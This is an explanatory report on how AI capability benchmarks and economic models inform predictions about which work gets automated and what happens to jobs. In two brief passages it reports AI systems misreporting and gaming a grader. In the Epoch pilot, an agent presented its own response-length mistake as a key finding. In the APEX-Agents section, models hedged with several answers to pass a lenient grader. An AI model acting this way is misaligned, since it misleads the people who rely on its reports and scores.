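# Which work is automated first: how measurements of AI capability shape decisions about deployment and jobs

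## From a test score to a staffing decision

Researchers measure an AI system's capabilities by giving it a set of tasks and recording how many it completes to a stated standard. Most systems that companies now consider for office work are language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write text or code in response to instructions. Several research groups and AI companies test these models on samples of professional work, such as drawing up a price quotation or valuing a company. Executives and commentators then use the scores to predict which work will be automated first and how many people employers will need afterwards.

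METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely shared chart of the time horizons of successive models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, but the chart covers only programming and AI research and does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks resemble what a new hire with little background could do in that time, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and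 have results that no algorithm can score.

### Tasks, workflows and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result. A workflow is a sequence of tasks, with handovers and checks, that produces something an organisation needs. A job is everything an employer pays one person to do, usually tasks from several workflows, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs.

An online shop that sells kitchen equipment might employ twenty people in customer support to answer routine queries, handle disputes and issue refunds. Telling a customer when a parcel will arrive is a task. Issuing a refund is a workflow in which someone reads the complaint, finds the order, compares the case with the returns policy, decides, releases the money and records the reason. For large sums, a supervisor approves the decision before anyone releases the money. Each job includes some of these tasks and workflows,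 along with work the shop may never have written down, such as noticing that one make of kettle keeps arriving with a cracked lid and telling the warehouse.

To study millions of jobs at once, researchers need a standard list of what people in each occupation do. In the United States that list is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database with more than 900 occupation profiles and more than 19,000 task statements. The U.S. Department of Labor sponsors it and collects the data through continuing surveys of workers, in some cases adding the views of occupation experts. The entry for customer service representatives on O*NET OnLine, the database's website, lists thirteen tasks, including giving information about products, refunding money or adjusting bills, and referring unresolved grievances to other departments. The kettle lids fall under another task, recommending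 improvements to products and packaging. The occupation had 2,814,000 employees in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a decline by 2034.

Researchers can use O*NET to estimate what share of an occupation's tasks a model could do, but the profile describes an occupation across the country and fits no single team exactly. One of the thirteen tasks is reviewing insurance policies to see whether they cover a loss, which nobody at the kitchen shop does. The profile also lists tasks without the order, handovers and checks that join them into a workflow. Some of what makes the job hard appears elsewhere in the entry. For example, 42% of the representatives surveyed deal with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day, but O*NET records this as a working condition, so a study that only counts tasks leaves this out.

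The word "task" also means different things in O*NET and in AI tests. An O*NET task such as "resolve billing complaints" is a kind of work that goes on all year, whereas a test task is a single case with its own files and right answer. METR defines its tasks as coherent units that nobody could easily split among several workers, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Anyone who applies test results to O*NET's task list has to assume that the test cases represent those that ordinarily come up at work, including the awkward ones.

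### Automation, augmentation and agents

Automation means that a system does a task, while augmentation means that a person does it with the system's help. If software answers a parcel query and sends the reply, the shop has automated the task. If the software drafts a reply that an employee corrects and sends, it has augmented the employee's work. Neither arrangement determines what happens to staffing. If employees can write replies twice as fast with the software's help, the shop may need fewer of them, while automating replies may only free someone to work on disputes. Labour substitution means employing fewer people, or employing people for fewer hours, because a system does work that employees used to do or that the employer would have hired someone to do.

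Automating one task often creates another, since somebody has to check the result. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of professional work for the research group Epoch AI. They expect that even very high scores would mean a change in how people work, with more of the day spent planning, delegating and checking, and less spent doing the work by hand. They compare this to programming, where coding agents have already had this effect.

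An agent is a language model that works through several steps using tools such as files, code or a browser. If a customer reports a broken kettle, a chatbot can explain the returns policy, while an agent can look up the order, apply the policy, issue the refund and update the customer's record. To do this, an agent needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a working environment. An agent with no connection to the order database will fail at every refund, however good its model is.

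A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold, then runs it six times on every task in the main set. If the scaffold suits the work poorly, the score may understate the model's ability. Brand and Burnham describe a test of freelance design projects in which one scaffold provided a Linux desktop. Photoshop does not run on Linux, so the models had to use less capable software.

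### Four questions

Discussions of AI and jobs often conflate four questions: whether a model can do the task, whether it is worth using, whether the organisation deploys it, and whether employment falls. At the kitchen shop, the answer to any of the first three can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

Answering a written query is close to what existing tests contain. GDPval, a test OpenAI drew up from the work of 44 occupations, includes a task in which a service representative at a government agency must write one email answering an inquiry about a retirement savings plan. If expert graders prefer the model's email to a professional's, the model can do that task. But the task doesn't include a reply from the customer. Brand and Burnham point out that the tests they reviewed give the system a single fixed prompt and grade a single set of outputs, while people at work go back and forth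 to find out what someone wants.

Whether the model is worth using also depends on things the grade doesn't measure, such as the time staff spend checking and correcting its work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee takes six minutes to decide a refund and that an agent decides nineteen out of twenty correctly. A supervisor needs five minutes to check each decision, because checking means opening the same order and reading the same complaint. Correcting the one wrong decision in twenty takes another twenty minutes, or an average of one minute per refund. The total is six minutes, so the shop saves no time and still has to pay for the software. With parcel queries, the agent might save time at the same accuracy, because a mistake about a delivery date does little harm and the shop may decide to send the replies unchecked.

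The shop may not deploy the agent even where the sums favour it. Its order system may be too old to connect to the agent, or its payment provider may require an employee to release the money. A real example is authorising drug refills, which earlier researchers rated as a task that a language model could fully speed up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agrees with the rating but had not observed anyone using Claude for the task. It lists legal constraints, particular software requirements and human verification steps among the possible reasons for such gaps.

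Now suppose the shop does deploy an agent, that parcel queries took up 40% of the team's hours, and that the agent answers nearly all of them. This would free eight people's time. The shop could dismiss eight people, but it could also leave posts empty as people resign, clear a backlog of disputes, or open the telephone line on Sundays. If business is growing, it might keep all twenty and not hire the five more it would otherwise have needed. Some of these choices would show up as unemployment, and others as fewer vacancies or better service.

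National figures show a similar gap between use and job losses. Anthropic measures an occupation's exposure to AI by how far AI could do its tasks and how far it already does them. Customer service representatives rank second, after computer programmers. Yet Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, and only tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Anthropic also cites a similar earlier forecast that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

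The answer to a later question also does not settle the earlier ones. A manager who trusts a good demonstration can deploy an agent that costs more than it saves. A company can freeze hiring because it expects AI to take over the work, before any agent has answered a customer. Employment in support can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a drop in sales, so a smaller team does not prove that a model can do the work.

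### Public benchmarks, in-house tests and trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems, with a rule for scoring the results. Because many models are tested on the same tasks, a public benchmark is good for comparing models and tracking progress. But its tasks differ from the work done in any particular workplace. Benchmark authors usually supply the needed information in tidy form, remove private data, and leave out the policies and habits of the company where the work would take place.

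An organisation can instead test models on its own work and by its own standards. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with six models and eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. They count that as failure, because any of these pieces of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, an agent capped response length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study.

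On one simple charting task, however, a model usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up in November, covered newer models. Two of them led Epoch's general index of AI capability, but none met the employee standard. Eleven tasks at one research organisation reveal little about kitchen shops or law firms, but they are more informative for Epoch's own decisions than a public ranking.

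The kitchen shop could run an equivalent test cheaply by giving an agent two hundred refund cases that the team has already closed. Supervisors would grade the agent's decisions and the employees' decisions without knowing which are which. This test wouldn't measure how customers react to the agent or whether busy employees keep checking its work after the first month. For that, the shop needs a trial in which the agent handles live work. It could give the agent to a random selection of employees and compare them with the rest on the time they take, the complaints they receive and the number of customers who have to write again.

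### Capability in late 2026

As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Performance remains uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

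Scores from 2025 are a poor guide to current models. When the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, was released, the best agent matched or beat the professional's work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a later best of 15.8%, achieved with stronger scaffolds as well as newer models. Time horizons have risen even faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate rose from about five hours to about twelve between two models released two and a half months apart. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge it.

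METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A support team's work also varies in how easily it can be checked. Anyone can compare a delivery date with the courier's record, but two experienced supervisors may disagree about whether a dispute ended fairly.

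### The evidence available

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the four questions. Benchmarks test whether a model can do a task. Economic theory describes when handing the task over would be profitable and what else would have to be true for employment to fall. Trials with people at work measure the gain or loss in a particular setting. Evidence on deployment comes from usage records, which cover only the customers of the AI company that keeps them, and from interviews and surveys in which organisations explain why they adopted a system or held back. Employment records show whether employers hire or keep fewer people in an occupation, but researchers still have to separate the effect of AI from other possible causes. Case reports of deployments that companies reversed or regretted show how a decision to deploy went wrong at particular firms, but not how often that happens.

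## Economic theory: when handing over a task pays

An employer deciding whether to give a task to an AI system can start by comparing working time. Suppose a person needs H minutes for the task. If the model tries first, it takes M minutes to produce an output, and a person takes R minutes to review it. The output is usable with probability w, and when it isn't, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

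M + R + (1 − w)H

which is less than H only if w exceeds (M + R)/H.

The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person an hour by hand and the model's running time is negligible. If a person can review the output in six minutes, the model is worth trying as long as it succeeds more than 10% of the time. If the review takes fifty minutes, it has to succeed more than 83% of the time. The time and money needed to check whether an output is right is its verification cost, which can differ widely between two tasks on which a model scores equally well.

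The formula assumes that correcting a failure takes no longer than starting again. Sometimes it takes less time, because a poor draft still saves some typing. It can also take more, as with the kitchen shop's refunds, where correcting a wrong decision took longer than deciding by hand. If correcting a failure takes F minutes, the break-even probability becomes 1 − (H − M − R)/F. For those refunds it is 95%, the same as the agent's success rate, so the shop saved no time.

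### Reviewing and redoing in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to estimate how much time and money OpenAI's models would save experts on 220 of its tasks. The professionals who supplied the tasks reported that they take 404 minutes on average, which costs $361 at the median wages for their occupations. Graders needed 109 minutes, at a cost of $86, to assess a model's output. For w, the paper uses the share of comparisons in which expert graders preferred the model's output to the professional's.

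In the table below, a ratio above 1 means that an expert who tries the model first is faster or cheaper than an expert working alone.

| Model | w | Speed, no review | Speed, one attempt | Speed, repeated attempts | Cost, one attempt | Cost, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
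| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 produces its output ninety times faster than an expert, but once the expert has reviewed everything and redone the failures, the speed-up is only 1.12 times. To break even, a model's output must pass review with a probability of 109/404, or about 27%, plus a little for the model's running time. GPT-4o's success rate is well below that, so using it slows the expert down, while o4-mini's is just above it.

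Each attempt requires another review, so retrying increases the gain if a single attempt is worthwhile and increases the loss if it isn't. The calculation uses the same chance of success for every attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the benefit of using models, since a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and review faster the second time. But a model that failed because the task was beyond its abilities may well fail again.

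Newer models succeed more often than these four, but review time limits the speed-up. With these inputs, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing even if the model never failed, so the speed-up could not exceed about 3.6 times. To exceed that limit, the employer would have to check faster or check only some of the outputs.

The measure w is also strict, because an output can be usable without being better than a professional's. When other experts re-examined a sample of the outputs on which GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic. If an employer redid only the bad and catastrophic outputs, at most 18% of all outputs would need redoing, and the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2 times, but the employer would be accepting some work that is worse than a professional's.

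### Errors that get past the reviewer

About 3% of the GPT-5 failures were catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The formula counts them like any other failure, on the assumption that somebody notices the mistake and redoes the work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, a person needs 60 minutes for a task, while running the model and reviewing its output takes 12. The output is usable 70% of the time, and the person does the task themselves the other 30%. Trying the model first therefore takes an average of 12 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 minutes, which at $50 an hour saves $25 per task on average.

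Now suppose that the reviewer misses some serious errors, so that the share of tasks with a serious error is 2 percentage points higher than when people work unaided. If each error costs $2,000, the expected extra cost is $40 per task. Handing the task over then loses $15 on average, even though the employee still finishes in half the time. The employer comes out ahead only if the increase in the error rate is below 1.25 percentage points.

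More checking might make handing over the task profitable. Ten more minutes of review cost $8.33. If the extra review catches three quarters of the hidden errors, the expected loss falls from $40 to $10, and after paying for the corrections the employer comes out about $6 ahead. If it catches only half, the employer still loses money.

Within a week, an employer can measure how much time a model saves, but it takes far longer to establish a difference of two percentage points in the rate of rare errors. On a test of 220 tasks, that difference amounts to four or five cases, and graders may miss the same errors that reviewers miss at work. If the model makes fewer serious errors than employees do, using it can pay even where it saves no time.

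### How errors compound over steps

An agent carrying out a workflow has to get a series of steps right. If it succeeds at each step with probability 95%, and failures are independent, its chance of completing twenty steps without an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Raising the success rate per step to 99% more than doubles that chance, to about 82%.

Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of errors at the others. Real errors probably cluster, since a muddled message from a customer may spoil five steps at once. In the extreme case, all the failures fall on the same 5% of customers, and the agent completes 95% of the workflows instead of 36%.

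The result is also weaker if the agent can recover from its errors. If it notices and repairs half of them, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it completes 60% of the twenty-step workflows. How often an agent can do this depends on the work. A program that crashes produces an error message, whereas a refund to the wrong customer may go unnoticed until somebody complains. Multiplying scores on short tasks therefore predicts success on long ones poorly, which is a reason to measure long tasks directly, as METR does.

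Having a person check every step can keep errors from compounding, but each check takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a company that can let AI run several consecutive steps, a "chain", and have a person check only the final output. A data scientist might ask an agent to find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the report. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt still needs only one check.

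In their numerical example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. The model succeeds at them with probabilities of 95%, 30% and 90%, and checking its outputs takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units. If each step is judged separately, the person should do the first two and the model the third. Checking the first step takes as long as doing it, and the model fails so often at the second that checking repeated attempts would take longer than doing it by hand. This division of labour takes 35.4 units of the person's time. If the model runs all three steps and the person checks only the final output, the whole chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so the person has to check almost four attempts on average. That takes only 15.6 units, even though the model now does the second step, at which it usually fails.

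The conclusion depends on two generous assumptions: that the final check reveals any earlier mistake, and that the only consequence of a failed attempt is another check. A final check can miss that a well-written report is based on the wrong data, and an agent that has paid out a refund by mistake can't undo the payment by trying again.

The order of steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two fairly easy for AI and two hard. When easy and hard steps alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI at all. When the two easy steps are next to each other, the company hands both to AI because a single check covers them. The two workflows contain the same work, so a count of the tasks that AI can do would give them the same score.

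Some evidence supports this pattern. Demirer and colleagues combined Anthropic's records of which tasks people give to Claude with a catalogue of business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than they would be by chance, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI in workflows where their neighbours did. For whole occupations, the researchers had a language model put the O\*NET tasks in order, then compared its orderings with independent ones. The results fit the theory but do not prove that saved checks are the cause, because neighbouring steps may use the same files or software, which would make AI convenient for all of them.

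### Fixed costs, scale and partial automation

Before an agent handles its first case, a company has to connect it to its records, write down policies that employees know only from memory, and test the result. These costs are roughly the same whether the company uses the agent a hundred times or a million. If the agent saves $25 per task, a company that spends $50,000 on adaptation recovers its money after 2,000 tasks. A large retailer might reach that number in days, while the kitchen shop might never reach it for an unusual kind of dispute.

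Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, add a choice about accuracy to this fixed cost. In their model, each company decides how accurate a computer vision system (software that interprets images) to pay for. More accurate systems need more training data, more computation or a larger model, and each addition helps less than the one before. They estimate that a small system that sorts images into two categories saves 80% of the human time spent on that decision. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size saves 91%. With 500 categories, the same change raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

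A company that minimises its costs stops improving an AI system when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the wages it saves. If the system is still less accurate than the work requires, people do the rest. In radiology, for example, software might separate normal scans from abnormal ones, while a radiologist makes the detailed diagnosis. Full automation would require the company to pay for the last and most expensive improvements, so partial automation is often cheaper even where full automation is technically possible.

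Li and colleagues took 420 visual tasks from O\*NET and asked 3,778 people who knew the occupations how accurate workers usually are. They estimated that if every firm had to develop its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for these tasks (8.4% under partial automation and 2.4% under full automation). More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, mostly because they are too small to recover the fixed cost.

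But if one system can serve everyone who does the same task, automation is profitable for 99.6% of the same wage bill, with full automation for 95.8%. Li and colleagues present partial automation as a lasting arrangement and not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their figures support this mainly when each firm bears the development cost alone. Even if systems are shared across the whole economy, the work that computer vision could profitably take over accounts for less than 4% of all US labour compensation.

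That last figure may not carry over to language models. It covers only the visual part of 420 tasks, a small fraction of those in O\*NET, whereas language models can be used for reading, writing, calculation and programming. Li and colleagues also assume that a company trains a separate vision system for each decision. A provider of language models spreads the cost of training over many tasks and customers, and a company can often adapt the model with written instructions and a scaffold. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes a related MIT study in which workers graded language models on thousands of text-based tasks from their own occupations. The models succeeded on average 47% to 73% of the time, depending on the group of occupations, where success meant that the output was at least minimally sufficient without edits. At those rates, trying a model first saves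 time if running it and reviewing its output takes less than roughly half to three quarters of the time the work takes by hand.

Other differences could make language models less profitable than the vision estimates suggest. Li and colleagues assume that a worker can pick up where the software leaves off, and they include no separate cost for checking its work. This may be reasonable when the software narrows an animal's identity from 500 possible species to five, but a reviewer of a legal memo may have to repeat much of the research to find the error. Each firm also still has its own adaptation costs, even if the provider has already paid for the model.

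### When automation raises the value of the remaining work

An employee can spend an hour saved on one task on the rest of the job, where it may be worth more. The calculations so far assume instead that the employer no longer needs that hour. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes production in which every task has to go well for the product to keep its value. It defines a worker's quality at a task as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker has done it, so a quality of 0.95 means an average loss of 5%. The qualities multiply across tasks, as success probabilities do over the steps of a workflow.

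Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the newsletter aleximas, sets out their equations. Suppose a worker spends two hours a day on each of four tasks and does each at quality 1. Software then takes over two of the tasks at quality q, so the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two. Quality in this model is proportional to time, so it doubles on those two tasks, and output changes from 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 to q × q × 2 × 2. If the software is as good as the worker was (q = 1), output quadruples. Output rises as long as q is above 0.5, so even software that is clearly worse than the worker can increase it. In general, if the company automates k of n tasks, output rises when qᵏ × (n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 1.

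Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Pay can rise under partial automation because the worker's remaining tasks become the bottleneck that limits the value of everything else. Measures that add up an occupation's exposed tasks will therefore overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other. The size of the effect in the example comes from the assumption that spending twice as long on a task doubles its quality. This may be roughly true of preparing for a difficult negotiation, but in the kitchen shop, an employee who has understood a dispute after ten minutes probably won't settle it twice as well after twenty. If extra time adds nothing to quality, the software has to match the worker before output rises at all.

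Whether employment grows as well depends on demand. The aleximas essay describes ten workers who each make one calculator a day until a new technology lets each make ten. If customers buy no more calculators, the firm needs one worker and dismisses nine. If the lower price increases sales more than tenfold, the firm hires. Economists call demand elastic when a fall in price produces a more than proportional rise in the quantity sold. The shop doesn't buy more customer support when it gets cheaper, because the number of disputes depends mainly on how many kettles it sells and how many arrive broken, though better support might bring some customers back.

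The number of tasks in a job matters too. If software takes over one task out of twenty, the firm still needs someone for the other nineteen. If it takes over the last one, the firm saves the whole salary, so it can justify a much larger investment. The aleximas essay therefore considers long-haul truck drivers more at risk than management consultants, although consultants use AI far more. A job can also look safe, and even become better paid, for as long as one essential task cannot be automated, and then disappear quickly once it can.

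*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, adds that pay becomes hard to predict as that point approaches, because the worker's contribution may be more valuable than ever but the firm has a credible alternative to employing the worker. Gans also notes that firms can redefine jobs after automating part of them. A hospital whose software reads scans might combine consultation and oversight of the software in one role, or split them between two specialists. Forecasts that assume today's job descriptions will miss either change.

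### Expert and inexpert tasks

In the O-ring example, it makes no difference which two of the four tasks the software takes, but this is the main question in the expertise model. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) observe that most jobs combine tasks requiring specialised knowledge with tasks that almost anyone could do, and that each worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated. If automation removes the simpler tasks, the rest of the job demands more expertise on average. Fewer people qualify, so wages rise and employment falls relative to other occupations. If it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so wages fall and employment rises.

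Their leading example is a pair of clerical occupations that lost routine work to computers. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with discrepancies and problems that need judgement. It took over pricing and record-keeping, the most skilled part of the job, from inventory clerks and left them with counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

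Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared or been added, and estimated the expertise each task requires from how rare and specialised its vocabulary is. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the same research, they report that wages rose by 18% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's expertise requirements. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks tended to grow, as one would expect when there is more work to do.

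Wages and employment that move in opposite directions suggest a change in who can do the job, since a simple fall in demand would push both down. But the changes in individual occupations could have other explanations. Autor and Thompson concede that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk produced more and customers did not need that much more bookkeeping. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand is elastic. The clerks' average wage could also have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left. For inventory clerks, the growth of online retail increased demand for warehouse work, regardless of any effect of software.

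Autor and Thompson assume that once a machine performs a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more. This assumption causes a problem when we apply their model to AI whose work has to be checked. If an agent drafts the kitchen shop's decisions on disputes and a person has to approve them, that person must still be able to recognise a bad one. The shop can hire less experienced staff only if it lets the decisions go out unchecked or finds a way for a novice to check them. When work is hard to check, demand for experts can therefore persist even after AI does most of it.

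### Which tasks go first, and what happens to jobs

Together, the cost models predict that companies will first hand over tasks that take a long time to do but little time to check, that many people do in the same way, and where a hidden error does little harm. Adjacent tasks in the same workflow come next, including some that AI does badly. Rare tasks and tasks with expensive hidden errors come late, even if a model scores well on them. This order can differ considerably from a ranking by benchmark score.

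We should also expect companies to automate several tasks at once rather than one at a time. In the chaining model, small improvements in AI may change nothing until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then companies hand over several steps at once. Gans and Goldfarb also expect companies to adopt automation in bundles, because automating one task changes the return on automating others. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reaches a similar result by considering how doing one task teaches people to do related ones better. Because of this learning, people may keep doing tasks that a machine could take over. Automating the first few tasks in a related group then adds little or nothing to output, but automating the rest adds more.

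The theories differ most on jobs. Suppose software takes over the simpler half of an occupation's tasks. If the amount of work stays fixed, fewer workers are needed. In the O-ring model, both pay and employment can rise if demand grows enough. Autor and Thompson's expertise model predicts higher pay and lower employment relative to other occupations. If software takes over the harder half instead, pay can still rise in the O-ring model, because workers have more time for the remaining tasks. The expertise model predicts that pay falls and more people enter the occupation.

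Automation can affect drivers very differently depending on which task it takes over. Satellite navigation removed the need to know a city's streets, and Krass points out that Uber and Lyft drivers now far outnumber taxi drivers. Self-driving software would take over driving itself, which is most of a long-haul trucker's job, and the aleximas essay warns that it could displace truckers entirely.

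## Benchmarks built from professional work

An employer's savings from giving a task to a model depend heavily on how often the model's output is usable. GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, three benchmarks released since the autumn of 2025, measure something close to this on samples of professional work. In February 2026 the best scores were 74%, 30% and 4% respectively. The models with these scores came out within a few months of each other, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the grading.

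### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the tasks for GDPval by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total pay, leaving out those in which less than 60% of the tasks are digital. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and a few take weeks.

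In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a quote to a prospective client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return the quote as an Excel file.

Experts in the same occupation then compare the model's file with a professional's, without being told which is which, and say which is better or call it a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which experts judge the model's file at least as good. Two experts agree on the same pair 71% of the time. Experts may sometimes recognise the model's file, because models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues graded only 220 of the tasks this way.

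When the researchers published their results in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. Experts most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok for not following instructions, and work by GPT-5 for its formatting. Some of these failures were easy to prevent. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared once the researchers told the model to convert its files to images and look at them. This instruction and other advice on checking its work raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

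By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI's next announcements do not compare the models with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, reports results from GDPval-AA, a separate version of the test that the company Artificial Analysis runs. It ranks models against each other with Elo ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means that a judge would prefer Sol's output in about four comparisons out of five. Models have therefore continued to improve at this kind of work since April, but the ratings don't measure how often they now match a professional.

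### APEX-Agents

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training and test data for AI, built APEX-Agents around the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of professionals first carried out 33 projects based on invented scenarios. Each team worked for five to ten days, with members in roles such as partner and analyst and one person playing the client. The emails, drafts and spreadsheets they produced, an average of 166 files per project, became the environment in which the agent has to work.

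The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by using these files. They tested drafts of the tasks on leading agents of the time and revised the drafts to make them harder. Other experts who did 96 of the tasks from scratch needed an average of 1.4 hours per task.

One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its earnings per share. The agent has to take the price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts of a particular date, then give the answer to two decimal places. The hard part is finding the right two files among the others, which, as Brand and Burnham note, include duplicates and half-finished work on unrelated projects.

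A language model grades the answer against a list of about four criteria, and the agent passes only if the answer meets all of them. In January 2026 the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30%. The January agents were also inconsistent. When Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task, GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but no agent passed more than 13.4% of the tasks in all eight runs.

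Vidgen and colleagues based the tasks on the professionals' core activities. In a survey of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, these activities took up an average of 47% of working time. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time.

In July 2026 Mercor noticed that some models were giving several answers to questions that had only one. Because the grader checked only whether the right answer was present, these models gained an advantage by hedging. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version that Mercor released in September. It has 240 tasks with clearer specifications, and a hedged answer scores zero. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%. By late October, Mercor's *APEX newsletter* reported scores of 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

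Both better agents and clearer specifications raised the scores from 30% to 82.4%. The average share of criteria that agents met on the original tasks is a better comparison. In January, the best agent averaged 39.5%. By early September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* showed the best agents averaging 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in investment banking.

### The Remote Labor Index

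*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that freelancers had already done. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, hired people through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for a sample of past work. They added some projects from other sources, for a total of 240 in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. A minority of very large projects raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

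The index excludes work that requires contact with the client or a team, and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. It therefore consists largely of things that people look at or listen to.

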